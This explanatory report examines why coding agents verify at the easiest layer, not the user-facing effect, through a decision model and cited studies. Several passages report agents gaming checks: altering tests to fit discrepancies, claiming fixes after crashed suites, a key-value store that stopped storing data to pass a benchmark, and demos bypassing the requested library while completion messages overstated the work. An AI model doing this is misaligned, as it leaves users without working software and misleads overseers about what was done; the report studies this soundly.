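# Why coding agents verify at the easiest observable layer instead of the user-facing effect

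## The levels at which a program can be checked

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that reads and edits a code base and runs commands in a loop until it declares the task done. *FeatureArc* (2026) reports that agents wrote virtually all of the committed code in 37% of the 13,000 real sessions in the SWE-chat data set.

Agents usually check their work before they hand it over, but the check often stops short of the user-facing effect. This effect is what the person or program using the software experiences, such as the page, the command's output, the live endpoint, or the imported library. An agent may reread its edit or run a few tests, then report the feature as finished without having used it. There are three main possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The agent's tools may make some checks much easier than others. Training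 may have rewarded only passing tests. Or the model may be able to run the right check but not tend to choose it unless prompted.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a discount code to a web shop's checkout. A customer with a $40 basket should be able to type SAVE10, see the total drop to $36, and pay that amount. The discount depends on three parts of the shop: a function that computes prices, a server with an endpoint (an address to which other programs send requests), and the checkout page in the customer's browser. The agent can check its work at several levels, which differ in how close they come to the user-facing effect.

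### From the source code to the placed order

The lowest level is reading the code. Suppose the price function takes the percentage as a number, and the agent's new code passes it the text "10". Both pieces look fine when read. Reading provides weak evidence even when a model does it carefully. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of agents that build on their own undetected mistakes, models reviewing a finished implementation barely beat chance.

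A type checker catches the text-for-number mistake, because it compares the kind of value each function accepts with the kind it receives. The build, which turns the source code into a program that can run, catches other mechanical mistakes, such as a missing file. Neither would catch a price function that takes off ten cents instead of ten percent, because ten is a number in both cases.

A unit test, which runs one function or component in isolation and compares the result with an expected one, can catch that defect. The function should return $36 for a $40 basket with the code SAVE10, but it returns $39.90, so the test fails. The agent fixes the arithmetic and the test passes, but the server may still be calling the old price function. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, where an internal merge routine passes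 the agent's own test while the live endpoint keeps the old behaviour. They class it as validating a stand-in. A proxy check is a check of a helper, stub or component that stands in for the requested behaviour.

The agent can find the stale endpoint by starting the server and sending it a request with curl, a command-line program for making web requests. The reply gives a total of $40, which exposes the defect. An integration test, which runs several components together but not the whole system, would also find the defect if the test included the code that handles requests.

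The endpoint may now correctly return $36 while the customer still pays $40. This can happen if the page computes the total in the browser with its own older copy of the formula instead of requesting it from the server. Only an end-to-end check, which tests the whole running system through the user's interface, exposes this error. For a web shop, that means using browser automation software such as Playwright, which lets a program open pages, click, type and take screenshots. The agent opens the checkout, types SAVE10, reads the total and places an order.

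A browser session can still be a poor check. Ogbemudia (2026), in *How to Make Your Coding Agent Check Its Work in the Browser*, describes agents that opened a page, saw that it had loaded and declared the verification complete. That isn't enough to catch the bugs he had in mind, such as a filter that updates the program's internal state but leaves the old data on the page, or a save that looks fine until someone refreshes. In the shop, the equivalent is a confirmation page that shows $36 when the order record holds $40. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, guards against this by checking the backend for the order itself.

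The level at which an agent can check the user-facing effect depends on the product. In *Agentic manual testing*, the programmer Simon Willison has agents try out a Python library with a one-line script, a web API with curl, and a web page with a real browser. A library's user is another program, so a script that imports the library and calls it reaches the user-facing effect. A unit test comes close if it calls the functions that outsiders import, not just an internal helper. If the shop sold its price calculation to other shops as a web service, the curl request would be the end-to-end check. Feng and colleagues apply this principle in their benchmark of 61 tasks, which range from command-line tools to browser applications, by testing each piece of software through its own public commands, APIs or user interface.

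### What the agent sees, and when it stops

The higher checks tend to take more work, but that alone does not explain how an agent can finish without noticing that it skipped one. The way the agent's loop works helps explain this. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and stopping rules. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a tool is a function the harness makes available to the model, and the most powerful tools run commands.

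Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle as OpenAI built it:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request.
2. The model produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that runs the tests.
3. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
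4. If it produces a message without a tool call, the turn ends and control returns to the user.

The model therefore knows the shop only through what comes back in step 3. Lecture slides from UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* give "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" as a typical tool result, with exit code 1, which signals that the command failed. If every test had passed, the model would have received a line reporting sixteen passed tests, with nothing about the checkout page. Many models can also take in a screenshot, but somebody has to ask for one. Bolin's sample tool list for Codex contains a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search and a user-added weather service. An agent with these tools can still control a browser by running a script through the shell, but only if the necessary software is installed and the agent thinks to do it.

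Step 4 leaves the decision to stop with the model. In Bolin's example, the closing message says that the agent has added a file, and the message ends the turn whether or not the file is any good. The basic loop doesn't compare the closing message with the state of the software. A harness can add that comparison, or keep the turn open until a certain check has run, but someone has to choose the check.

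### Oracles and graders

Running the software at the right level produces an observation, and something must then decide whether that observation is right. Software engineers call this the oracle, and it can be, for example, a test suite or a reference program. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns false. To judge that answer, the oracle needs the rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. In the shop, somebody must likewise know whether SAVE10 applies to the shipping fee.

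If the agent writes both the price function and its test, it can build the same misunderstanding about shipping into both, and the test will pass. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests written by the same AI as the code no longer serve as independent evidence. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 completed agent runs on engineering simulations whose submissions had failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculation shared an unvalidated assumption or error. Checking at a higher level does not fix this, because an agent that misunderstands shipping will also accept the wrong total in a browser.

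A grader is the oracle that produces a benchmark score or a training reward, and it is separate from the agent's own checks. Anthropic's guide similarly distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. When a grader supplies the reward in training and doesn't measure exactly what its designers wanted, it can lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

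Most graders for coding agents are modelled on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 public Python projects, together with the tests that came with each human fix. The model under evaluation gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Once it has finished, the evaluation software applies its patch (the list of changed lines) and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second, with a median of 51 tests per task, passed both times and is used to check that the patch hasn't broken existing behaviour. A patch counts as a solution only if every test passes, and nothing the agent did along the way affects the score. A benchmark needs tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify, and Jimenez and colleagues chose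 coding because running unit tests makes verification easy. Anthropic gives similar reasons for the popularity of code-based graders, which it describes as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible.

Under this scheme, if the shop's developers had written tests only for the price function, the task would count as solved even if the patched page ignored the discount. It is harder to say how often real graders have this gap. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 tasks that one model had not reliably solved and found material flaws in 59.4%, mostly tests that reject correct solutions, which is the opposite fault. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. In that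 second audit, tests that check too little of the requested feature were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to OpenAI's automated pipeline. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had project maintainers review patches that had passed the grader, and they would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a patch for untidy code as well as for wrong behaviour, so that result is only loosely about levels.

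### Four failures that look alike from outside

When an agent announces a working discount code and the customer still pays $40, the checking may have failed in any of four ways:

1. The agent ran no check. It edited the checkout and wrote its closing message.
2. The agent checked at the wrong level. It ran the unit test of the price function, which passed, and never opened the page.
3. The agent checked at the right level and misread the result. It took a screenshot in which the total still stood at $40 and concluded that the discount worked.
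4. The agent reported a check falsely. Its message describes a test order that it never placed.

This report is about the wrong-level check, in which a coding agent verifies its work at the easiest observable layer instead of checking the effect the user sees. This failure is hard to catch because everything the agent reports about what it ran can be true. Studies cannot always separate it from other failures, so their figures sometimes include those too.

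Agents seem to rarely skip checking altogether, at least in command-line work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) had language models mark, in the transcripts of ten agents, the point where each agent first had a complete solution. They then rebuilt the solution from that point and ran the official grader on it. The agents then checked their work in 99.53% of cases, but their checks exposed only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. When a check found no error, the solution was right 51.52% of the time. All ten agents ran in the same harness, which may have encouraged the checking. A check could have missed an error because it was at the wrong level, because it was at the right level but covered too few cases, or because the agent misread the result, and the figures don't separate these causes.

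Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the level at which agents check. In 75.3% of the failed runs in their benchmark, the agent either left out a relevant check along the user's path or validated a helper, stub or proxy instead. This figure combines agents that checked nothing with agents that checked the wrong thing. Wrong-level checks probably account for most of it, since Luo and colleagues seldom saw an agent skip checking entirely, but this inference relies on two different benchmarks. The figure also covers only failed runs, and agents that succeeded may have skipped the user's path just as often and succeeded by luck.

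Agents misread checks in several ways. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, 12.0% of the failed submissions came from agents that found a discrepancy and changed the test, or their interpretation of its result, to accommodate it. Another 6.0% came from agents that edited the program after testing it and submitted it without retesting. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a subtler case. The task was to make an explicit "flush" command in Django, a Python web framework, send waiting output to its destination. One model's patch left that command ineffective and made every "write" flush the output as a side effect. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote again, and checked only whether any flush had occurred, so the patch passed and the model claimed the fix. The patch had also broken a kind of output that used to work.

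Gao also records an agent that claimed a fix after its own edit had crashed both requested test suites before they reached a single test. An outside observer can't easily tell whether the agent misread the crash or made a false report. In a separate, cleaner experiment by Gao, two models received records of test runs and had to state the facts, the verdict and how much the evidence covered. All 122 verdicts received were correct, but of the 128 responses assigned, 16 misreported facts and another 11 got the facts right but claimed more than the check had covered.

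Willison built a tool called Showboat partly to discourage agents from reporting false results. It runs each command itself and copies the real output into a document, which makes it harder for the agent to record a result that didn't happen. A Showboat document could still contain only passing unit tests.

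## A decision model: when the cheaper check wins

An agent is sometimes right to stop at the unit test, because a browser session takes time and money that the defects it would find don't always justify. A small model shows when the cheaper check is the better choice, and why an agent may choose it more often than its user would like. The model's numbers are assumed for illustration.

Suppose a change contains a defect with probability p. A check finds that defect with probability d and costs c to run. A defect that ships, and so reaches the user, costs L. On average the check avoids a loss of p × d × L, so its net value is:

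**p × d × L − c**

For the discount code, let p be 0.3. A unit test of the price function takes 1 unit of effort and finds 40% of the possible defects, while a browser session takes 10 units and finds 90%.

| Cost of a shipped defect (L) | Value of the unit test | Value of the browser session |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | −7.3 |
| 60 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 11 | 17 |

The browser session becomes worth running at about L = 37. But if the agent can run only one check, the unit test is the better choice until L reaches 60, and the browser session is better above that.

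The probability p and the loss L only matter through their product. A careful one-line change with a 3% chance of a defect and L = 100 gives the same values as the table's first row. The unit test can therefore be the right choice even when a defect would cause a large loss, as long as a defect is unlikely.

### After the unit test passes

An agent can run both checks, and it usually runs the unit test first. Assume that the unit test never fails on correct code, and that the browser session finds every defect the unit test finds. Of 100 changes like this one, 30 contain a defect. The unit test catches 12 of these and passes the other 88 changes, 18 of which are defective. The chance of a defect after a pass is therefore 18/88, or about 20%.

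The browser session would catch 15 of those 18, so its value is now 15/88 × L − 10, which is positive if L exceeds about 59. Before the unit test ran, the threshold was 37. An agent that drops the browser session once its tests pass may therefore be choosing correctly, if the stakes are modest.

On hard tasks, 20% is probably too optimistic. In the runs that Luo and colleagues examined, 48% of solutions were wrong even though the agent's check had found no error. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the browser session is worth running when L is about 25 or higher.

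The order of the checks matters too. If the agent opened the browser first, it would find a defect the unit test could have caught in 12 of the 100 sessions, and it would have to repeat those sessions after the fix. Running the unit test first uses 100 units in total and avoids 120 units of wasted sessions.

### The case for the cheap check

Software companies made this trade-off long before coding agents existed. *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality* (Herzig, Greiler and colleagues, 2015) describes a system built at Microsoft that skips a test when running it is expected to cost more than skipping it. The cost of running a test includes machine time and the risk of a false alarm, which took $9.60 of an engineer's time to inspect. The cost of skipping it is the probability that it would have found a real defect, multiplied by $4.20 per affected developer per hour of delay.

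In a replay of more than 37 million past test runs, the system would have skipped 35% of the runs for Office, 41% for Windows and more than half for Dynamics, Microsoft's business software, and it would have saved money on all three. At least one test run would have missed 0.2% of the defects in Windows and 13.4% in Dynamics, the lowest and highest rates of the three. But the system could only postpone a test, because every test still had to run on every change before the product shipped.

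End-to-end checks are natural candidates for skipping. *What Makes a Good End-to-End Test?* (Bender, 2016) calls them slower, less reliable and more expensive to maintain than unit or integration tests, but still a critical part of the mix. The Google Testing Blog (2020) recommends a pyramid with many unit tests at the bottom, some integration tests in the middle and a few end-to-end tests at the top. In *Test Pyramid*, Martin Fowler treats high-level tests as a second line of defence. He argues that when one fails, a unit test is also missing or wrong, so developers should reproduce the bug in a unit test before fixing it.

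Many end-to-end tests are also flaky, meaning they can both pass and fail on the same code. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky browser tests from 26 projects and could identify a cause from the test code and log for only 36 of them. The most common cause was an unstable network or external service, which accounted for 27% of all the tests. An agent that sees a flaky test fail may spend a long time looking for a defect that isn't there.

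The model can include the cost of false alarms. Suppose the browser session raises a false alarm on 20% of correct changes, and each alarm costs 10 to investigate. With 70% of changes correct, this adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.4 to the average cost of a session and raises the threshold for switching between the two checks from 60 to about 69.

The assumed detection rate of 90% is also generous. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to test 100 AI-built web applications through a browser. The best model found 33% of the known defects and the worst found 15%. Only 22% to 35% of the failures the models reported were real. Testing one application took between 0.9 and 7.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes. If the browser session in the example found 33% of defects instead of 90%, it would only break even at L = 100, and the unit test would beat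 it whatever the stakes.

That comparison makes browser checks look somewhat worse than they are. Kong and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The models also had to work out what to test in a whole application, which is harder than checking one feature the agent has just built.

Checking more often doesn't necessarily help either. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a verifier judged the individual steps of a coding agent on 500 SWE-bench tasks. The agent solved 76.6% of the tasks when the verifier judged 4% of its steps, and 76.0% when the verifier judged every step. Judging 4% of the steps cost 1.29 times as much as running the agent without a verifier, and judging every step cost 2.32 times as much. However, SWE-bench grades with tests, so the result doesn't show how much checking users would want.

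In *Put Browser Verification at the End of the Agent Loop*, Phoenix applies the same reasoning to coding agents. His agents run the type checker, unit tests, integration tests and build first, because starting a server and logging in can take minutes, and a simple type error can make that work pointless. Stale servers and expired sessions can also look like product defects. But he says the agent should reproduce browser-only bugs, such as a button hidden behind an overlay, before it edits anything. A fast scripted browser test can run alongside the ordinary tests.

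These arguments make a convincing case for running the easier checks first and for skipping the browser when little is at stake, but not for reporting an important feature as finished after only a unit test. Phoenix still requires the browser pass at the end, and Microsoft's system still ran every test before release. The complaint about maintenance applies mainly to permanent test suites, since an agent that opens the checkout once and places an order leaves no test to maintain.

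### When the grader's loss replaces the user's

So far L has been the user's loss. During training, though, an agent loses reward only for defects that the grader detects. Suppose the grader detects exactly the defects that the unit test finds, and that a failed grade reduces the reward by 100. The unit test is still worth 11. The browser session's value drops from 17 to 2, because most of the defects it finds no longer affect the reward.

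Once the unit test has passed, the browser session can only find defects that the grader cannot detect, so its value is −10, whatever the size of the reward. Using fewer resources for the session reduces the loss but never turns it into a gain. In general, a check that finds only defects the grader cannot detect is not worth running for an agent that maximizes only reward. Real graders are less extreme, because their hidden tests differ from the agent's own and may cover a defect that a browser session reveals.

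In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove a more general version. They build on the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people with several duties shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, but the grader measures only some of them, so the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured ones than its user would want.

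The agent can still care about the user: it puts weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the grader and 1 − λ on the user's own goals. If a shipped defect causes the user a loss of 100 that the grader cannot detect, the agent counts it as a loss of (1 − λ) × 100. In the discount example, a browser session after a passing unit test is worthwhile to the agent only if it counts the loss as at least 59, so it will open the checkout page only if λ is below about 0.41. The theorem gives the direction of the distortion but not its size. Estimating λ would require comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

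Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. The number of possible interactions between tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and they expect spending on evaluation to grow more slowly. This seems less certain, because they assume a separate evaluation cost for each aspect of quality. A single order placed through the checkout exercises the page, the server and the price function together, so an end-to-end grader could cover many interactions at once.

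### Goodhart's law and the store that stopped storing

Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies it to training. At first, outputs that earn a high reward also tend to be good. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs for which the reward is a poor guide.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model produces two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a strange third answer 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward mixes quality with an irrelevant score and comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Between the two ordinary answers, which make up 98% of the output, the better one has the higher reward. But a system that searches for the highest reward will choose the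 third answer, which is the worst.

A passing unit test can lose value as evidence in the same way. It is good evidence when a programmer wrote the code for a customer and happened to test it, but weaker when training has favoured whatever code passes tests.

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which agents built key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. After about twelve attempts without progress, one store became about six times faster on a standard benchmark. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found that the agent had worked out the fixed rule the benchmark used to generate each value from its key and a small seed. The store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a client asked for it. The correctness checks passed because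 the answers were correct, but the database no longer stored the data.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use this store to explain two gaps between passing an evaluation and satisfying a user. A requirement gap opens when the written specification omits or distorts something users want. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, because it seemed too obvious. A model gap opens when the test conditions differ from those in real use ("model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model). The benchmark used predictable values, while real customers store values that no rule can reproduce.

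Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells the story from a talk by Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, and points out that fixing one gap would not necessarily have fixed the other. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this particular trick, but if the benchmark had kept its predictable values, the faulty store would still have passed every test even with a written requirement to store the data.

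The correctness checks in this case wrote values to the store and read them back, as a client would. Even an end-to-end check like this can therefore pass a useless program if its inputs are unrealistic.

Most wrong-level checks involve a simpler problem, which Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap. The requirements and assumed conditions may both be fine, but the evaluator accepts a program that breaks the requirements, usually because its tests don't cover enough. In the web shop, the user asked for a total of $36, and the agent could have closed this gap by opening the available page, but it never did. If the agent tests the checkout against a fake payment service that accepts any amount, it has a model gap, which a more realistic environment can narrow. Uncertainty about whether SAVE10 applies to the shipping fee is a requirement gap, which the agent can only settle by asking.

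Krentsel and colleagues suggest arranging evaluators in order of increasing realism and cost, so that the cheap ones filter out bad candidates early. Routine changes can rely on inexpensive automation, while changes with serious consequences need more realistic evaluation and more human attention. This works only if candidates that pass a cheap check are likely to pass the next one, and someone has to measure whether they do.

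### Where the model may fail

The reward version of the model assumes that the agent acts as if it maximised reward, whether or not it calculates anything. Even this may be too strong. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested the assumption in *Calibrate-Then-Act* with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which had to answer questions about data files without knowing their format. The agent could run a test that revealed one feature of the format, or guess and run its code straight away. Each action reduced the final reward, and the researchers varied the relative size of the two reductions.

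The agent always tested first, even when the penalty for running the code was small. Training on a reward that included these penalties raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but it still always tested first. It began to vary its choices sensibly when the researchers gave it estimated probabilities for each format. In a simpler puzzle about finding a prize in one of three boxes, the untrained model followed the best strategy in 23% of cases without the probabilities and 94% with them.

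The agents in this experiment tested too much, the opposite of the problem in the web shop, but the result still suggests that an agent's checking may be a habit that responds only weakly to costs. However, an 8-billion-parameter model may be a poor guide to the much larger models that people use for coding. The experiment also gave the agent a list of available tests, while an agent working on a shop has to think of opening the checkout without such a list.

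The model also assumes that running a check has some downside for the agent. A user pays for tokens and waits for the result, but a grader like the one for SWE-bench scores only the final patch, so an extra browser session has no direct downside for the agent. It may still have an indirect one if training limits the number of steps, the running time or the amount of text the agent can take in. If there is no downside at all, a check that finds only invisible defects is worth exactly zero, and the decision model doesn't predict whether the agent will run it.

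Finally, an agent in ordinary use usually earns no reward, because its training has ended. It acts on the tendencies that training produced, which may carry over to new situations in ways that no calculation of reward would predict.

### Three explanations and their predictions

The model and its weak points lead to three explanations for why an agent stops at the easy check.

The first is **tool costs**. The agent considers the user's loss, but the browser session's cost is too high, perhaps because the harness has no browser and the agent would have to install one. If a ready-made browser cut the cost of a session from 10 to 2, the agent would switch from the unit test to the browser session at about L = 7 instead of 60. After a passing unit test, the session would be worth running from about L = 12 instead of 59.

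The **training reward** explanation concerns L. The agent has learned to act on the losses its grader could detect, and a broken page was not one of them. A browser that takes less effort to use makes little difference, because using it still earns no reward. A new grader that operates the page would make a difference, but only after the agent is trained further with it.

The formula assumes that the agent compares all the available checks, so it doesn't cover a **missing disposition**. In this case, the agent may be able to use a browser, and doing so may be well worth the effort, but it doesn't consider opening the page. A reminder should then help immediately. A new grader might help slowly, because an agent that never opens the page in training is never rewarded for it.

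| Explanation | The harness supplies a browser | Training uses a grader that operates the page | The user only reminds the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool costs | The agent starts using it unprompted | Little change while the browser stays expensive | Little change, or a costly workaround |
| Training reward | The browser stays mostly unused | More page checks after retraining | Some change, if training also rewarded following instructions |
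| Missing disposition | The browser stays mostly unused | More page checks, if the agent sometimes tries them in training | A large and immediate change |

More than one explanation can be true of the same agent. An agent may lack the disposition to look at the page because its training reward never gave it a reason to. The reward then explains the behaviour during training, and the missing disposition explains it afterwards.

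The reminder is the least decisive of the three tests. Developers train models to follow instructions, so an agent that opens the page when told to may not have thought of it before, or may be doing it because training rewarded obedience. How it carries out the check gives some indication of which. If it loads the page and declares success without looking for defects, the training reward explanation fits better. An agent that types in the code, compares the totals and fixes what it finds probably just hadn't thought to check.

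Giving the agent a browser is a cleaner test in principle, but teams that add one usually add instructions for using it. If the agent then starts checking pages, the reason could be that checking now takes less effort or that the instructions reminded it to check. Even without instructions, the harness includes the browser in the list of tools it sends to the model, which may be enough of a reminder.

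## A controlled experiment: one task with and without a visible test suite

The three explanations predict different things when an agent gets a better check. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two coding agents at Microsoft the same job with and without a suite of browser tests. Without the suite, the agents built real but unfinished libraries and relied on unit tests. With it, they passed almost all the browser tests, but in 7 of 12 runs a demo page did some of the work that the requested library should have done.

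### The task and the three conditions

The agents had to rebuild the table component of Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface parts, in Angular, a framework for building web pages. The original has about 5,800 lines written for React, a different framework. Users can sort and select the table's rows, resize its columns and move between cells with the arrow keys. The agents could read the original's source code, and whatever it did counted as correct, including its bugs. An agent that was unsure how the table should behave could therefore look it up, while the agent in the web shop had no way to look up the shipping fee.

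The task file specified a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos". The user is another developer who wants to import the table into their own application.

The grader was a suite of 222 Playwright tests, each covering one behaviour, such as whether the sort arrow moves to the column a user clicks. The original passes all of them. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests open a demo, a set of small pages that show the table in use. Normally they used the demo the agent had built.

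Both agents were versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. One ran Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times in each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- In c0, the agent has no access to the tests. Its instructions tell it to build and test its components, to verify that they behave like the original, and to exit when it believes the work is complete and correct.
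- In c3, the agent can run the tests with a single command, wild-test. The instructions tell it to use the command "as a development aid, not as the goal". It also gets a copy of the original's demo pages.
- In c9, the agent has the same resources, but the warning is gone. "Use 'wild-test' to verify" now appears under the heading "Your goal". The agent should fix whatever fails, run the tests again, and exit when they pass and it has covered what the task requires.

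The agent sees each test's name and whether it passed, but never the test's code. Ma and colleagues argue that an agent can't reverse-engineer the tests from this. Some names do contain the expected answer, such as "cell height is 34px (smaller than medium 44px)", but the agent could find the same number in the original's source.

The table below gives the results. The last column counts how many of four parts of the component (selection, sorting, resizing and arrow-key navigation) the library lacked or the demo bypassed.

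| Agent | Condition | Scores out of 222 | Parts missing or bypassed, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | c0 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | c3 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | c9 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT | c0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT | c3 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT | c9 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The GPT run that scored 161 in c3 never ran the tests. The other eleven runs with access to the tests each scored 221 or 222.

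### Without the tests

The six c0 libraries missed between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. All six still had working code for selection, sorting and resizing, and five had the packaging file needed to publish an Angular library. Each agent also wrote between 1 and 11 unit test files, but these did not exercise the interactive behaviour that the browser tests cover, and no c0 run started Playwright.

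Ma and colleagues searched the logs for signs that the agents had considered a browser check, and found none in five of the six runs. In the sixth, Claude started a server and saw that the HTML rendered. It considered "a more comprehensive end-to-end test with a headless browser" (a browser that runs without a visible window), but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". Its library later failed 33 browser tests, which was still the best score of the six. The other five agents may also have considered a browser check, because the logs contain only summaries of the models' reasoning and the providers encrypt the rest.

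Ma and colleagues report that no c0 agent shipped a demo, so they wrote one for each library to score these runs. The scores therefore depended partly on the researchers' code. One early demo supplied navigation behaviour that the library lacked, and removing that behaviour lowered the score from 170 to 148. After comparing all six demos with the original's, the researchers put the remaining discrepancies at 1 to 8 behaviours per run, far fewer than the 33 that even the best library missed.

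The c0 run that scored 165 may have included a demo, since Claude's closing message describes a demo application with sorting and selection. If so, Claude had already built a page and only had to click through it in a browser.

### Could the agents have used a browser?

The agents worked in a container with ordinary developer tools and unrestricted internet access, and they could install software, including Playwright, without asking. But no browser was ready for use. GitHub's *Overview of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which covers a standard way of adding tools to agents, lists only GitHub's own tool server as built into the CLI. By contrast, GitHub's cloud agent comes with Playwright already configured, as GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser* (July 2025). To check its work in a browser, a c0 agent would have had to install one, build a demo and decide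 what to click.

That takes real effort, so the experiment doesn't rule out the tool-cost explanation, but it does make it less convincing. Claude's c0 runs lasted only 17 to 27 minutes, while its runs with the tests lasted 65 to 221 minutes and called the test command 35 to 114 times. No run in any condition hit a time or token limit. The c0 agents therefore stopped long before they had to, and setting up a browser would probably have taken a small part of the time they left unused.

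The agent that turned down the browser check didn't mention effort either. It thought the unit tests had already covered what mattered. In the decision model's terms, it judged the chance of a remaining defect to be low when dozens of behaviours were still wrong. Making the browser check easier would not correct that estimate, but it might make the mistake matter less, since a check that takes almost no effort is worth running even when a defect seems unlikely.

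Comparing c0 with c3 can't show how much the effort of checking in a browser matters, because c3 simultaneously adds a browser check that someone else has written, a reminder that it exists, and a list of the behaviours to reproduce. Running the c0 task in both GitHub's CLI and its cloud agent would come closer to isolating the effect of that effort, though the two products may also differ in other ways.

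### The library audit

Near-perfect scores in c3 and c9 do not show where the behaviour comes from. A sorting test clicks a column header in the demo and checks the order of the rows, which is the same whether the demo calls the library's sorting code or contains its own.

Ma and colleagues therefore examined the delivered code. They chose selection, sorting, resizing and arrow-key navigation because each of these has to keep track of something that changes, such as which rows the user has selected. For each part they took three steps:

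1. They found the library's code for that part and checked whether it did the actual work. For resizing, the library has to store and change the column width, and drawing a handle is not enough.
2. They found the demo pages that the tests opened.
3. They counted the places where the demo used the library's code for that part. An import that only helps the type checker didn't count.

A part passed the audit if the library implemented it and the demo used that implementation. It was dead if the library had a complete version that the demo never called, and missing from the library if only the demo implemented it.

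Of the 48 parts in the twelve c3 and c9 runs, 12 were dead and 8 were missing. The dead and missing parts were spread over two of Claude's six runs and five of GPT's six. In one Claude run, the library drew the resize handle and reported how far the user had dragged it, but only the demo calculated the new column width. One GPT run produced a single 1,758-line file with no library, but its closing message listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing".

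Dead code is harder to notice than missing code. In another run, GPT reported that it had added "selection/sort/sizing services" and that 222 tests had passed. Both statements were true. A developer reading them would assume that the tests had exercised the services in the library, but the demo never called those services.

Arrow-key navigation stayed in use in 10 of the 11 runs that had a demo, while the other three parts often didn't. The task file specified navigation as Angular directives, which a page can use by adding an attribute to an element, and selection and sorting as services, which the demo has to import and call. Ma and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the pattern, but they didn't test it. If they are right, the agents used the library where doing so was easy and rewrote the behaviour where using the library took more work.

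### Disabling the library's code

A script can miscount references, so the researchers confirmed their verdicts with an ablation. They replaced a library method with a no-op, a version that does nothing, and reran the relevant tests to see whether they depended on it. The code still compiled, so any new failure had to come from the missing behaviour.

Resizing is the clearest example. In c9, one Claude run and one GPT run both scored 222, including all 29 resize tests. When the researchers disabled the method in Claude's library that set a column's width, 12 of the 29 tests failed because the demo relied on it. The other 17 presumably check things that don't require the width to change, such as when the handle appears.

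GPT's library had a similar method, but all 29 tests still passed with it disabled. The tests instead exercised the demo's own resize function, which added the distance dragged to the current width and kept the result above a minimum.

The researchers likewise disabled each of the twelve dead parts, and the results did not change. They could not do this for the eight missing parts because there was nothing to disable. As further controls, they disabled arrow-key navigation in two runs where the audit had found it in use. This broke 15 of 34 tests in a Claude run and 7 of 34 in a GPT run.

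The ablation shows that the tests never depended on the dead code, but that code might still work. GPT's unused sorting service, for example, might sort correctly if a developer imported it. Ma and colleagues could have written new demos around the dead libraries and scored those, as they did for c0, but the paper reports no such scores. It is therefore unclear whether access to the tests made these libraries worse or only left them unchecked.

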